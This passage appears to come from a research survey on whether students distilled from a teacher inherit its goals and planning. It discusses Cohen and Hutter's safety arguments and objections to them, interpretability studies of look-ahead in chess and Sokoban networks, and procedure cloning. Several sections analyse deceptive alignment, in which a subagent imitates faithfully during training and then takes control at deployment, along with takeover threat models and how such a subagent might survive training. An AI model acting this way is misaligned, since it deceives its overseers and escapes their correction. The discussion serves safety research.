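A defender of Krueger might answer that in a few contexts all the recorded actions happen to be optimal, and that the student might learn to plan without limits in those contexts only. But a student has to model the whole dataset. Cohen and Hutter say it would be a "curiously cumbersome" model in which people act like people in most contexts but optimally for goals X, Y and Z in contexts A, B and C. The exceptions make the model longer without making it more accurate. They also consider whether an untidy learning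 process might settle on a wrong explanation that differs only slightly from the right one. They reply that an explanation is scored in training by its own fit to the data, so if a small edit would improve the fit, an advanced learner will probably make it.

Krueger found the point about evidence strong but was not sure it was decisive, because neural networks may not learn the way an ideal statistician does. A network might first learn the general idea that people plan, and only later learn the limits of human planning and the rules of thumb people use. In between, it would plan without those limits. This period seems less worrying when a student learns from fixed recordings, since its outputs affect only its own weights. It would matter if the developer stopped training too early, or used on-policy distillation and let a half-trained student act in a real environment.

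The reply is much more convincing about world domination than about smaller errors. Planning to seize all resources differs from human conduct in almost every situation, but planning two months ahead instead of one might change only a handful of the shopkeeper's orders. Cohen and Hutter set out only to show that an imitator would probably not cause human extinction. Everything they say is consistent with a student that falls well short of matching its teacher's goals and pursues a slightly wrong end with roughly human skill.

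### Does simulating a planner require having one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued more directly in a 2023 tweet that anything that can simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning (working out which actions would achieve a given goal) must contain the ability to do those things. Hubinger and colleagues had already made a similar suggestion. They reasoned that people often act as optimisers, so a system that can reason about people can probably reason about optimisation, and could reuse the same machinery to do some optimising itself. They thought this might happen even in tasks that don't involve predicting people, as long as people generated the training data.

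That is an argument for a loose mechanism match. To show that the imitator would be dangerous, it needs another premise. Cohen and Hutter state this premise as the claim that the reasoning subroutine will probably discover that gaining control over humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and will therefore do it. They object that human means-end reasoning is "a bit lazy" and usually doesn't lead to that conclusion. Reasoning that would lead to it uses every available resource, and nobody has shown that simulating such reasoning helps predict anything people do.

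They also identify what they call a more basic mistake. A planning subroutine takes a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what the actions do, and returns a plan. Suppose the student is predicting someone who wants to manufacture computers and whose available actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money. The subroutine works out which keys to press. But no computers get made unless something presses the keys, and the student uses the plan only to predict what the person will type.

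Cohen and Hutter allow one exception, in which the actions available to the subroutine consist of writing values into the memory locations where it stores its answer. Finishing the calculation would then carry out the plan. But the only reason given for the student to have a planning subroutine is that it needs one to imitate people, and imitating people never involves giving the subroutine those actions as inputs.

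Similarly, a student that copied the maze program's search might use it to look for the corner instead of the coin. So a researcher who found the search and showed that it works like the teacher's would still have to find out what its target is.

This reply addresses only part of the risk. It gives reason to think that a stray subroutine is unlikely to act on its own, but many students are now agents whose outputs are carried out as actions. If such a student predicts that its teacher would send a certain email, the email is sent. Whether that is safe depends on whether the teacher's plans are safe.

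The same dependence affects the reply to an argument based on a story by Gwern Branwen. In Cohen and Hutter's version, a student that imitates human text comes to treat its recent outputs as the origin story of a superintelligent AI, then continues the story in the usual way, by taking over the world. They answer that the author it imitates doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation would describe a fictional takeover but contain no plan that works in reality. This reply is convincing for human authors, but it would not apply to a student whose teacher could devise such a plan.

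### Optimisers that come before the imitation

In online debates about these arguments, alignment researchers have distinguished two ways in which an optimiser could be related to imitation. Imitation can produce an optimiser, when a student learns to search because its teacher searches. In a maze, such a student looks for the coin, or perhaps for the corner. An optimiser can also produce the imitation, when the student contains something that pursues an objective of its own and selects accurate predictions as a way of achieving it. In the maze, this student might search through possible answers for the one the teacher is most likely to give. Most real networks would presumably fall somewhere in between.

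An optimiser that results from imitation has at least some chance of sharing the teacher's goal, because the teacher's choices shaped it. An optimiser that instead produces the imitation copies the teacher's behaviour only as a means to some other end, and could stop as soon as copying no longer served that end.

One participant in the debate argued that any optimisation in existing language models clearly came more from imitation than from having to solve hard problems. They said the easiest way to get a model to optimise something was to have it imitate people doing so, and that it was much harder to set up a prediction task that required the model to solve a difficult problem itself. This was reasonable evidence about models trained almost entirely to predict text, but it is weaker evidence about current models, which also go through extensive reinforcement learning (training that rewards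 good results).

Others expect imitation to become more likely to produce a dangerous planner as models improve. A full description of a human brain would be very long, so a learner might do better with a general reasoner that works out what people are like from its knowledge of the world, including how evolution and education shaped them. Such a reasoner would be an agent in its own right, and more sophisticated than the training process that produced it. The main objection is that this reasoning, even if simple to describe, may take more computation than a network's fixed number of layers allows. Those who expect the change have not been able to name a milestone that would show it was happening.

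In 2008, Yudkowsky gave an early argument that imitation could produce an optimiser of this kind. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct it in five steps. First, imitating people means predicting what they will do. Second, very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and think about. Third, those decisions need a goal, which is to predict accurately. Fourth, most goals are easiest to achieve after taking control of humanity and its resources. Fifth, the part of the network that directs attention will recognise this and try to take control.

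They reply that predicting the next action is a short-term goal, so world domination would do little to help achieve it. Their main objection is that the attention-directing part's choices have only ever had effects inside the computation that produces the prediction. A model of its influence that covers only that computation therefore fits all its experience.

A model in which the same choices affect the outside world needs an extra component that specifies how each possible choice would change that world. Detailed knowledge of the Earth doesn't supply this component, because the Earth contains only the choices that were actually made, and a planner has to compare those with choices it could have made instead. By Occam's razor, the part that directs attention should therefore settle on the narrower model, and nothing should lead it to search for ways of influencing anything else.

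This reply is strongest when the student trains on fixed recordings. In on-policy distillation, the student's earlier words become part of its later input, so its choices have visible effects that outlast a single computation. Standard on-policy methods don't reward the student for steering its future inputs, but Cohen and Hutter's claim that such effects are never visible would no longer be true.

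### Deceptive alignment in an imitator

Hubinger and colleagues coined the term deceptive alignment for a system that behaves well in training so that training will not change its goal, and intends to pursue that goal later. Their examples were agents trained by reinforcement learning, and they claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen. Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument to imitation by comparing two networks that fit the recordings equally well.

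One network simulates what a person might do and outputs the resulting probabilities. The other contains a subagent, a component with its own goal. The subagent accurately models itself as part of a program running on a machine on Earth, and predicts that training will change its weights to make its output more human and that its output will affect the world after training. It therefore imitates people faithfully until deployment, and then takes control. Testing the two networks against the recordings cannot tell them apart, because the subagent deliberately makes their outputs match.

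Cohen and Hutter doubt that a subagent would represent a world that continues after the next weight update, or identify itself with a particular piece of software. Training creates and preserves a subagent only to the extent that it makes the predictions more accurate. A subagent that does both of these things is more complicated than one that doesn't, and predicts no better.

They also argue that training would gradually remove the subagent. To pass as human, the deceptive network must contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve this part's answer every time. Training should therefore replace the subagent with a constant "yes", or reuse its weights for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. The subagent cannot prevent this by choosing its outputs cleverly, because its only real choice is whether to approve,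 and that one choice cannot cancel an update to a vast number of weights.

How quickly this would happen is hard to say. Suppose the network's output is

σ(a) · h + (1 − σ(a)) · r

where h is the prediction of human behaviour, r is any alternative and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) is the subagent's approval, which lies between 0 and 1. As long as h predicts better than r, training raises a. But the strength of the push is roughly proportional to σ(a)(1 − σ(a)), which is 0.25 when a = 0 and only 0.00005 when a = 10. Once approval is nearly total, the loss has almost no effect on the subagent, which could then survive because training neglects it. It would not need to control the updates at all.

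Other pressures would still act on the subagent. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it removes one part in 100,000 per step, a weight that nothing else maintains loses 63% of its value over 100,000 steps. Training may also reuse the subagent's weights for other tasks. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a network that has learned to name the subject of an image and the artist of a piece of music gradually loses the ability to recognise artists if its training continues on images alone. They expect the same to happen to a subagent that shares its weights with the part of the network that imitates people. They acknowledge that the argument depends on the network's architecture and is not conclusive.

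### When the teacher is not a safe person to copy

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter named Matthew agreed with the paper's conclusion but objected to the claim that human behaviour is a safe target. Matthew argued that no human has ever controlled humanity because none has been able to, so there are no data on what people would do if they suddenly acquired that power, and some would certainly use it to subjugate everyone else. On this view, imitators are probably safe because they won't be powerful enough to do much harm, which is less reassuring than if they were safe because they had human motives.

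Another participant replied that a good imitator would gain power gradually, as people do, and would lose interest in gaining more, since a person who has $10 million has little reason to take great risks for $10 trillion. Matthew accepted that this makes very risky behaviour less likely, but maintained that people gain power slowly because they cannot gain it faster.

A commenter on the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that people, and therefore imitations of people, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published by the AI safety organisation LawZero, warns that systems with human-like drives and superhuman abilities could be dangerous. Even a student that matched a person's goals perfectly could be unsafe if it were much faster than a person or ran as a million copies.

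The dispute changes more fundamentally when the teacher is a machine planner. Cohen and Hutter grant that their point about telling human plans from optimal ones doesn't apply if every recorded action was optimal. They doubt that anyone could assemble such a dataset, because people generally can't recognise which actions are optimal. But the maze program produces one automatically, because it always finds the shortest route. A student that infers an optimal planner from the program's moves is therefore correct.

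In the maze this is harmless, because the program can only move from square to square. The recordings contain no attempts to seize power, but the program never had the opportunity, so they are not evidence of restraint. Matthew's objection about people applies even more strongly here. If someone gave the student actions the teacher lacked, the data would not show how the teacher would have used them.

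Krueger's argument about missing limits also becomes more plausible. Suppose a teacher repairs software, plans at most 20 steps ahead and always asks permission before deleting a file. If none of the recorded repairs needed a longer plan or a deletion, a student with neither limit fits the records exactly. If the two limits together take 50 bits to describe, and each situation in which they changed the teacher's move provides 6.6 bits of evidence, 8 such situations would be enough to favour a student that has them. Human records are so varied that they probably contain many such situations by accident. For a specialised machine teacher, the developer may have to create them deliberately.

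Cohen and Hutter start from the premise that a student indistinguishable from its teacher is safe, which does not hold if the teacher is misaligned. If the teacher sabotages 1 in 100 of the tests it writes, and the recordings include the sabotage, the student with the lowest loss will also sabotage 1 in 100. If the teacher misbehaves only in situations the recordings don't include, the loss does not train the student to copy the misbehaviour. The student should then behave better than its teacher, if Cohen and Hutter are right about cumbersome exceptions. That prediction assumes that the teacher's hidden disposition does not affect its ordinary outputs. Experimenters can check this by planting a disposition in a teacher and training a student on the rest of the teacher's behaviour.

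### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Cohen and Hutter defend only pure imitation, which developers rarely use alone. Developers typically take a model that predicts text and train it further by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for departing too far from the original predictions. They hope the model will pursue the reward only in ways that a trusted person might. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that this method is unreliable when the original model is a Bayesian imitator, which assigns some probability to every explanation that fits the data.

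The penalty can fail to prevent reckless behaviour. Suppose that in an unfamiliar situation the imitator assigns a 1% probability to a person doing something reckless. A trained agent that always does the reckless thing incurs a penalty of log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits. If it then continues exactly as the imitator predicts a person would after such a start, it incurs no further penalty, however long the plan takes. A large enough reward outweighs those 6.6 bits. The imitator's uncertainty about people is desirable in a predictor, but it makes the penalty a weak constraint on a strong optimiser. An imitator could therefore be safe in the way Cohen and Hutter describe and still provide little protection once further training had given it a different objective.

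### Iterated distillation and amplification

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification, a way of building very capable systems that depends directly on what students inherit. A developer first trains a student to answer questions as a trusted person would. In the amplification step, the person splits a hard question into parts, gives them to many copies of the student and combines the answers. This team is slow, but it can answer harder questions than the person could alone. In the distillation step, the developer trains a new student to give the team's answers quickly. Copies of the new student then assist the person in the next round.

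The argument resembles a proof by induction. If the first student has the person's goals, if a team of such students led by the person also has them, and if distillation always preserves them, then every later student will have them too. The argument therefore requires a goal match in every round of distillation, but not a mechanism match. A complete mechanism match would defeat the purpose, since the new student is supposed to replace a slow procedure with a fast one.

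Cohen and Hutter's argument supports the first round of the induction, where the teacher is a person. From the second round on, the teacher is a person with perhaps a thousand artificial assistants. Its answers may be unlike anything a human has produced, so a student that gave very unusual answers would no longer stand out as a bad imitation. Whether the target is safe then depends on whether the earlier rounds went well, which the argument was supposed to establish.

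Krueger's concern applies at the same point. The team's answers come from a long process of planning and delegation, but the new student may train only on the questions and final answers. A team member might have rejected a promising idea because it would have harmed someone. If the rejected idea leaves no trace in the answers, a student that would have pursued it fits the data equally well. Also training on the team's intermediate steps would give the student more evidence of such restraint, but would lose some of the speed that distillation was meant to provide.

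Small errors also matter more when a system consults its own students. When a team asks its assistants 1,000 questions and each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, the chance of at least one badly wrong answer is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, if the errors are independent. The team can catch independent errors by asking several assistants the same question. But the assistants are copies of one student, so they would all share any flaw in its goal, and a vote would not reveal it.

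Yudkowsky's overall objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* was that he could not see any concrete setup in which all the parts of the scheme would work at the same time. He considered the difficulties severe. Christiano replied that they were all legitimate and that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, but not with Yudkowsky's account of what Christiano believed.

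AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, improves through a similar cycle. A search uses the program's network to find better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network then trains to predict those moves. The goal stays fixed from round to round because the network also trains on the result of each game, which the rules determine. In Christiano's scheme, the only comparable check on whether a student still has the person's goals is people's own judgement of its answers, which become harder to assess with every round.

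## Networks trained to reproduce the results of a search

Strong chess engines are the closest real equivalent of the maze program. They choose moves by searching through possible continuations, and the code of the leading ones is public, so researchers know which procedure the teacher follows. Several groups have trained neural networks on the results of these searches. The student network is given a position and the search result for it, but none of the continuations the engine searched.

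Most research on what such students learn concerns Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero. In competition, Leela's network guides a search. Researchers can also switch the search off and play the move the network ranks highest. The network computes this ranking in a single pass through its layers, so any planning must happen within that pass.

### How a search becomes a training target

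Leela's network has a policy output, which gives a probability to each legal move, and a value output, which predicts whether the game will end in a win, a draw or a loss. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how training works:

1. An existing network plays games against itself with the help of Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, the search follows promising moves and replies from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
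2. The value output estimates who is winning there, and the search uses the estimate to update its record of every move on the way. This counts as one visit to the move it started with.
3. After a set number of visits, the engine plays the move with the most visits.
4. The developers train the policy output to predict, from the position alone, the share of visits that each move received. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions. They train the value output on the result of the game.

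In AlphaZero's version of the search, each step follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value the search has found so far after move a, P(a) is the probability the policy output assigns to the move, n(a) is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and c is a constant. The choice of which move to explore depends largely on the policy output at first, and more on the values as visits accumulate.

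Suppose a player has two moves, and the existing network gives 95% to a quiet move and 5% to a queen sacrifice. Values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The quiet move is worth 0.2 and the sacrifice 0.8, but the search counts a move as 0 until it has tried it. With c = 1.5, the first 35 visits all go to the quiet move. Then the search tries the sacrifice, finds it much better, and makes most of its remaining visits there. After 600 visits, the sacrifice has about 90% of them. A student that repeated the existing network's probabilities would have a loss 2.4 higher than one that predicted the visit shares exactly.

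This is soft distillation with an unusual teacher, a search guided by an earlier network. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) say they trained a newer Leela network by distilling a search-augmented version of one model into another. Their data came from searches of 600 positions per move. They found that students reached almost the same strength whether the network inside the search was a transformer or an older convolutional design, which suggests that the strength of the search matters much more than the kind of network guiding it.

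The target marks the sacrifice as good but doesn't include the replies and follow-up moves that make it work. Procedure cloning, by contrast, also trains the student on the search's intermediate steps. Leela learns from game results as well as by imitation. Because its policy and value outputs share layers, what it learns from the results can also affect its choice of moves.

### Look-ahead in a single pass

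Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, gave the first evidence that one of these students represents future moves. Their network had learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles their network got wrong and the ones a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for those. About 22,500 remained.

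In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Leela's transformer keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that if the network represented the rook move while choosing the knight move, it would do so in the activations for h4.

They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle they found a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly altered the main network's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. They ran the main network on both boards, then reran it on the original board, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If this made the winning move much less probable, the replaced activations must have held information that the network was using.

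They measured the effect in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10 of 15, patching the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the destination of the immediate move obviously matter too. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

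Further evidence came from the attention heads, which move information between positions in a transformer. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the destination of the later move back to the destination of the immediate one. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

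Other heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the later move was a rook move, they cut the connections leading out of its destination in the rook heads, so the network could still represent the move but not what the rook would do from there. In puzzles with longer solutions, these cuts lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

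The researchers trained a probe, a small separate model that takes a network's activations as input, to identify the player's next move after the opponent's reply. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

The patching and the cuts show that representations of a future move affect the present choice, so the network has look-ahead. It is less clear how often the network uses it, because the selection favoured positions that seem to require look-ahead. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, usually to capture the piece, compared with 47% of the original collection. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed elsewhere.

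Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would require before calling its computation a search.

### Does the network compare lines of play?

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for more distant moves and for alternatives. In puzzles with longer solutions, Cruz found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' turns. The seventh move was close to the limit, since a probe could seldom identify its square, though it did better than a probe trained on a random network.

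The mechanism also varied with the type of position. The layer 12 head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. It also mattered more in lines ending in checkmate. In the shorter puzzles, no single head had a strong effect when the opponent moved to a different square. A general search routine would presumably treat these cases alike, so the variation suggests a collection of more specialised mechanisms.

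To study alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities. Patching the square of the move that would follow B often raised the odds of A, and patching the square of the move that would follow A often raised the odds of B. The later moves in both lines therefore affect the choice. But the network could produce this result without comparing the lines. The softmax makes the probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability, even if separate components computed the two scores.

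Later work on a newer Leela network suggests that the computations for different moves are mostly separate. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, approximated each layer with a large set of simpler components, of which only a few are active at once. For the network's top two moves in each position, they listed the 100 components that most affected each move's probability. On average, only 7% of the components on either list appeared on both. The overlap was 1.6% when the network strongly favoured one move and 8.4% when it had no clear favourite. Switching off a component also affected later components on the same move's list much more than those on the other move's list.

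Scoring several moves in parallel and picking the best might count as a simple search under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, if the scores represent an objective such as the chance of winning. It would still differ from the teacher's search, which uses earlier results to choose which moves to examine next. In the queen sacrifice example, a single good result redirected most of the later visits, and none of these experiments found anything similar in Leela's single pass. Cruz also acknowledges that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The evidence supports at most a partial match between the teacher's and student's mechanisms, in that both use information about future moves.

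### Solutions that disappear before the output

In one position that Lin and colleagues examined, White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. Any search that looked one move ahead would find this move. The network gave it a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave another move, a pawn capture. When the researchers switched off a component that detected one of White's pawns near the king, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. The network had evidently computed most of what it needed to find the move.

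Sandmann and colleagues showed that such failures are common. They used a technique called the logit lens, which feeds the activations after each layer directly into the policy output, to see which move the network would have chosen without the remaining layers. In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice in an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. To rule out puzzles in which the network found the right first move but couldn't continue, they kept only those in which it gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the correct moves up to that point had been played.

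The researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found the same patterns, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. A probe could identify the player's next move after the opponent's reply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Cutting the key connection in layer 12 again lowered the winning move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. The look-ahead also contributed to the intermediate solutions. Among puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first one layer before the end, cutting that connection dropped the move from first place 29.9% of the time.

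The late layers appeared to favour safer moves. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues used formulas from an old version of the chess engine Stockfish to calculate how the moves favoured at each layer would affect features such as king safety. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

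To test whether this shift caused the failures, they reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They derived the vector from ordinary positions, not from puzzles. Adding it at layer 13 led the network to solve 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

That is strong evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but the intervention does more than reveal solutions the network had already computed. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the intervention also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The intervention probably makes aggressive moves more likely overall, and such moves tend to be correct in puzzles. With the same setting, the network solved 519 puzzles in the general set that it had previously failed, and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

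Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training on every forgotten puzzle to check whether the student had learned its caution from a teacher that also overlooked sacrifices. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. The student therefore fails to match its teacher's behaviour in these positions. Such positions probably never occurred in training, so the student may be applying a preference that suits ordinary games to rare positions where it is wrong.

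In forgotten puzzles, the network's look-ahead passes the tests that Jenner and colleagues used and raises the probability of the winning move, but it does not determine what the network plays. Someone who found the mechanism and predicted that the network would play the sacrifice would be wrong thousands of times, while someone who saw only the quiet move might wrongly conclude that the network could not find the sacrifice. In the teacher, the search decides the move directly, because the engine plays whichever move has the most visits. For a full mechanism match, the student's look-ahead would have to decide its move just as directly.

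The network's value output suggests that it has not acquired a different goal, such as staying safe instead of winning. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move the network chose. But this doesn't establish that its goal matches the teacher's, because winning is the aim in every puzzle.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) argues that imitating a search is a poor way to train a network that will play without searching. For example, a sacrifice that needs four exact follow-up moves is a good choice for an engine that will search again at every turn, but risky for a network that may miss one of those moves. The training positions also come from games played with search, so they differ from those the network reaches when it plays without it.

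The researchers trained a newer Leela network further on games it played against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on puzzles and from 77% to 81% on checkmates in four moves. In 71% of the original network's failures, the winning move had been its second choice. After the extra training, the network still failed the puzzles where it had originally given the solution a probability below about 5%. When the researchers trained the network on puzzles alone, it improved more at puzzles but became much weaker in full games. A preference for safe moves may therefore make the network fail some puzzles while helping it in ordinary play.

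### How close the student comes to the search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates of Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine with a more traditional search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. To play, their program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate, so the comparison between moves takes place outside the network.

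Ruoss and colleagues compared the resulting network with other programs in a tournament and on 10,000 puzzles. They measured strength in Elo, a scale on which a player rated 400 above its opponent should score about 91% of the available points.

| Program | Searches while playing? | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
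| Largest student | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela with 400 search simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Leela's policy output alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |

The student does far better than memorisation could explain, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. Yet given the 412-point gap between them, the student should score only about 8.5 points out of 100 against its teacher. It matches the teacher well on most single positions, but small errors accumulate over a game.

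Some of the remaining difference comes from information that the training targets left out. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports how many moves the checkmate will take. Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such positions as a 100% chance of winning, so the student could not learn to prefer a checkmate in three moves to one in five. It sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any, and could draw the game as a result. The researchers fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in overwhelmingly won positions.

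The choice of target also affected ordinary play. A smaller model trained on the estimated value of every legal move scored 83.3% on puzzles, while one trained to copy Stockfish's best move (behaviour cloning) scored 65.7%. Much of that difference came from the amount of training data, because each position supplies one best move but a value for every legal move. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers equalised the amount of data.

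Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Accuracy on puzzles was 54.7% with 2 layers, 79.5% with 8 and 81.3% with 16, then fell slightly with 32. The improvement with depth would make sense if the network spread a step-by-step computation over its layers, but depth can help for other reasons. They did not examine the network's activations, so their results do not show whether it looks ahead.

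Newer students have narrowed the gap. Monroe and colleagues' largest Leela network reached an Elo of 2374 when it played the policy output's top move, and 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the best. They fixed the scale by keeping Ruoss and colleagues' largest model at its rating of 2299. Choosing from the policy output also took less than a fiftieth of the earlier model's computation. Monroe and colleagues credit much of the gain to an architecture better suited to the geometry of the board, which suggests that the earlier model's design, rather than a limit on what a network can learn from search results, caused part of its shortfall.

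### Planning learned from reward

A network can learn to plan without imitating a planner, so the teacher's lookahead may not be the reason Leela's network looks ahead. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban from rewards, without a teacher or a built-in model of the game. Its network is recurrent, meaning it carries its internal state from one step to the next, and it runs its three layers three times before each move. The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter that square and the direction in which the agent would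 next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The agent built its routes gradually, extending several at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, much like a search from both ends. In some levels it first formed a direct route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the plans they decoded became more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from this extra time around when its representations of future moves became clear.

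To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never enter this square" to the activations along the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they intervened in the final layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% for random vectors. Similar interventions on a box's route succeeded in 80.6% of levels, compared with 4.1% for random vectors. Box interventions in the first layer were less reliable, with a success rate of 56.2%, compared with 31.5% for random vectors.

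*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyses the weights of a Sokoban network to explain how the network builds its plans.

This is stronger evidence of planning than there is for Leela. The researchers could read a whole plan, watch the agent revise it, and change its actions over many steps by altering the plan. The agent's recurrence may help explain the difference, since it lets the agent store a partial plan and return to it. But recurrence may not be essential, because Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban agent.

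The Sokoban results make it harder to say where Leela's look-ahead came from. Looking ahead helps a network predict a strong engine's moves, just as it helps an agent earn rewards, so either kind of training could develop it from scratch. To show that a student had inherited its teacher's procedure, researchers would need to compare students whose teachers choose equally good moves in different ways. Monroe and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing networks inside the search, but they kept the search itself the same and measured only the students' strength.

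An earlier paper on how distilled planners behave in new settings, *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (2018), warns that a network distilled from optimal plans may generalise poorly if its training settings are too similar. In unfamiliar mazes, a learner that had only watched its demonstrator never succeeded, while one that had learned to draw out new behaviour by interacting with the demonstrator succeeded 36% of the time. The second learner could have done better because it knew more about the demonstrator's goal, had learned a better way of planning or had seen more varied examples.

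A cloned Sokoban agent would allow a more direct test, but no published study appears to have trained one and looked for the teacher's plans inside it. Researchers can already read and alter the original agent's plans. They could train a student only on that agent's recorded moves, fit the same kinds of probe and try to redirect the student along the longer route. If the interventions worked on both networks, and the student also revised its plans when given extra time, that would be good evidence that the two share a mechanism. If the student solved ordinary levels but had no plan to alter, it would be reproducing the teacher's behaviour by another method.

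## Students trained on the teacher's written steps

A student trained only on a teacher's moves has to infer how the teacher chose them. Many teachers could also provide their intermediate steps. A search program can record the squares it examines, and many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Training on these steps gives the student more evidence about the teacher's procedure. It also lets the student carry out the procedure in writing, over many forward passes, whereas the chess networks had to fit any look-ahead into a single pass.

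### Copying a search step by step

*Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on mazes. The teacher used breadth-first search, which examines every square one step from the player, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It then traces the route back to find the first move.

In a small example, the player stands at square A. One path leads left to B and then down to C, a dead end. The other leads up to D, right to E and right again to F, where the coin is. In a simplified version of the researchers' method, the program takes a snapshot of the map after each stage:

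| Snapshot | New marks on the map |
|---|---|
| 1 | B (entered by going left), D (entered by going up) |
| 2 | C (entered by going down), E (entered by going right) |
| 3 | F (entered by going right): coin found |
| 4 | E is on the route: go right |
| 5 | D is on the route: go right |
| 6 | A is on the route: go up |

A student trained on moves alone receives one label for this position, "up". Its labels over the whole run are "up", "right" and "right", which also fit the rule "go up if you can, otherwise go right". The other student also receives the snapshots, which add 72 labelled squares on a 4-by-3 map. The simple rule cannot predict these labels, because it gives no reason to mark the dead end at C.

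Yang and colleagues call the second kind of training procedure cloning. If x₀ is the maze, x₁ to x₆ are the snapshots and a is the move, the two losses are

moves alone: −log q(a | x₀)

procedure cloning: −Σ log q(xₗ | xₗ₋₁) − log q(a | x₆)

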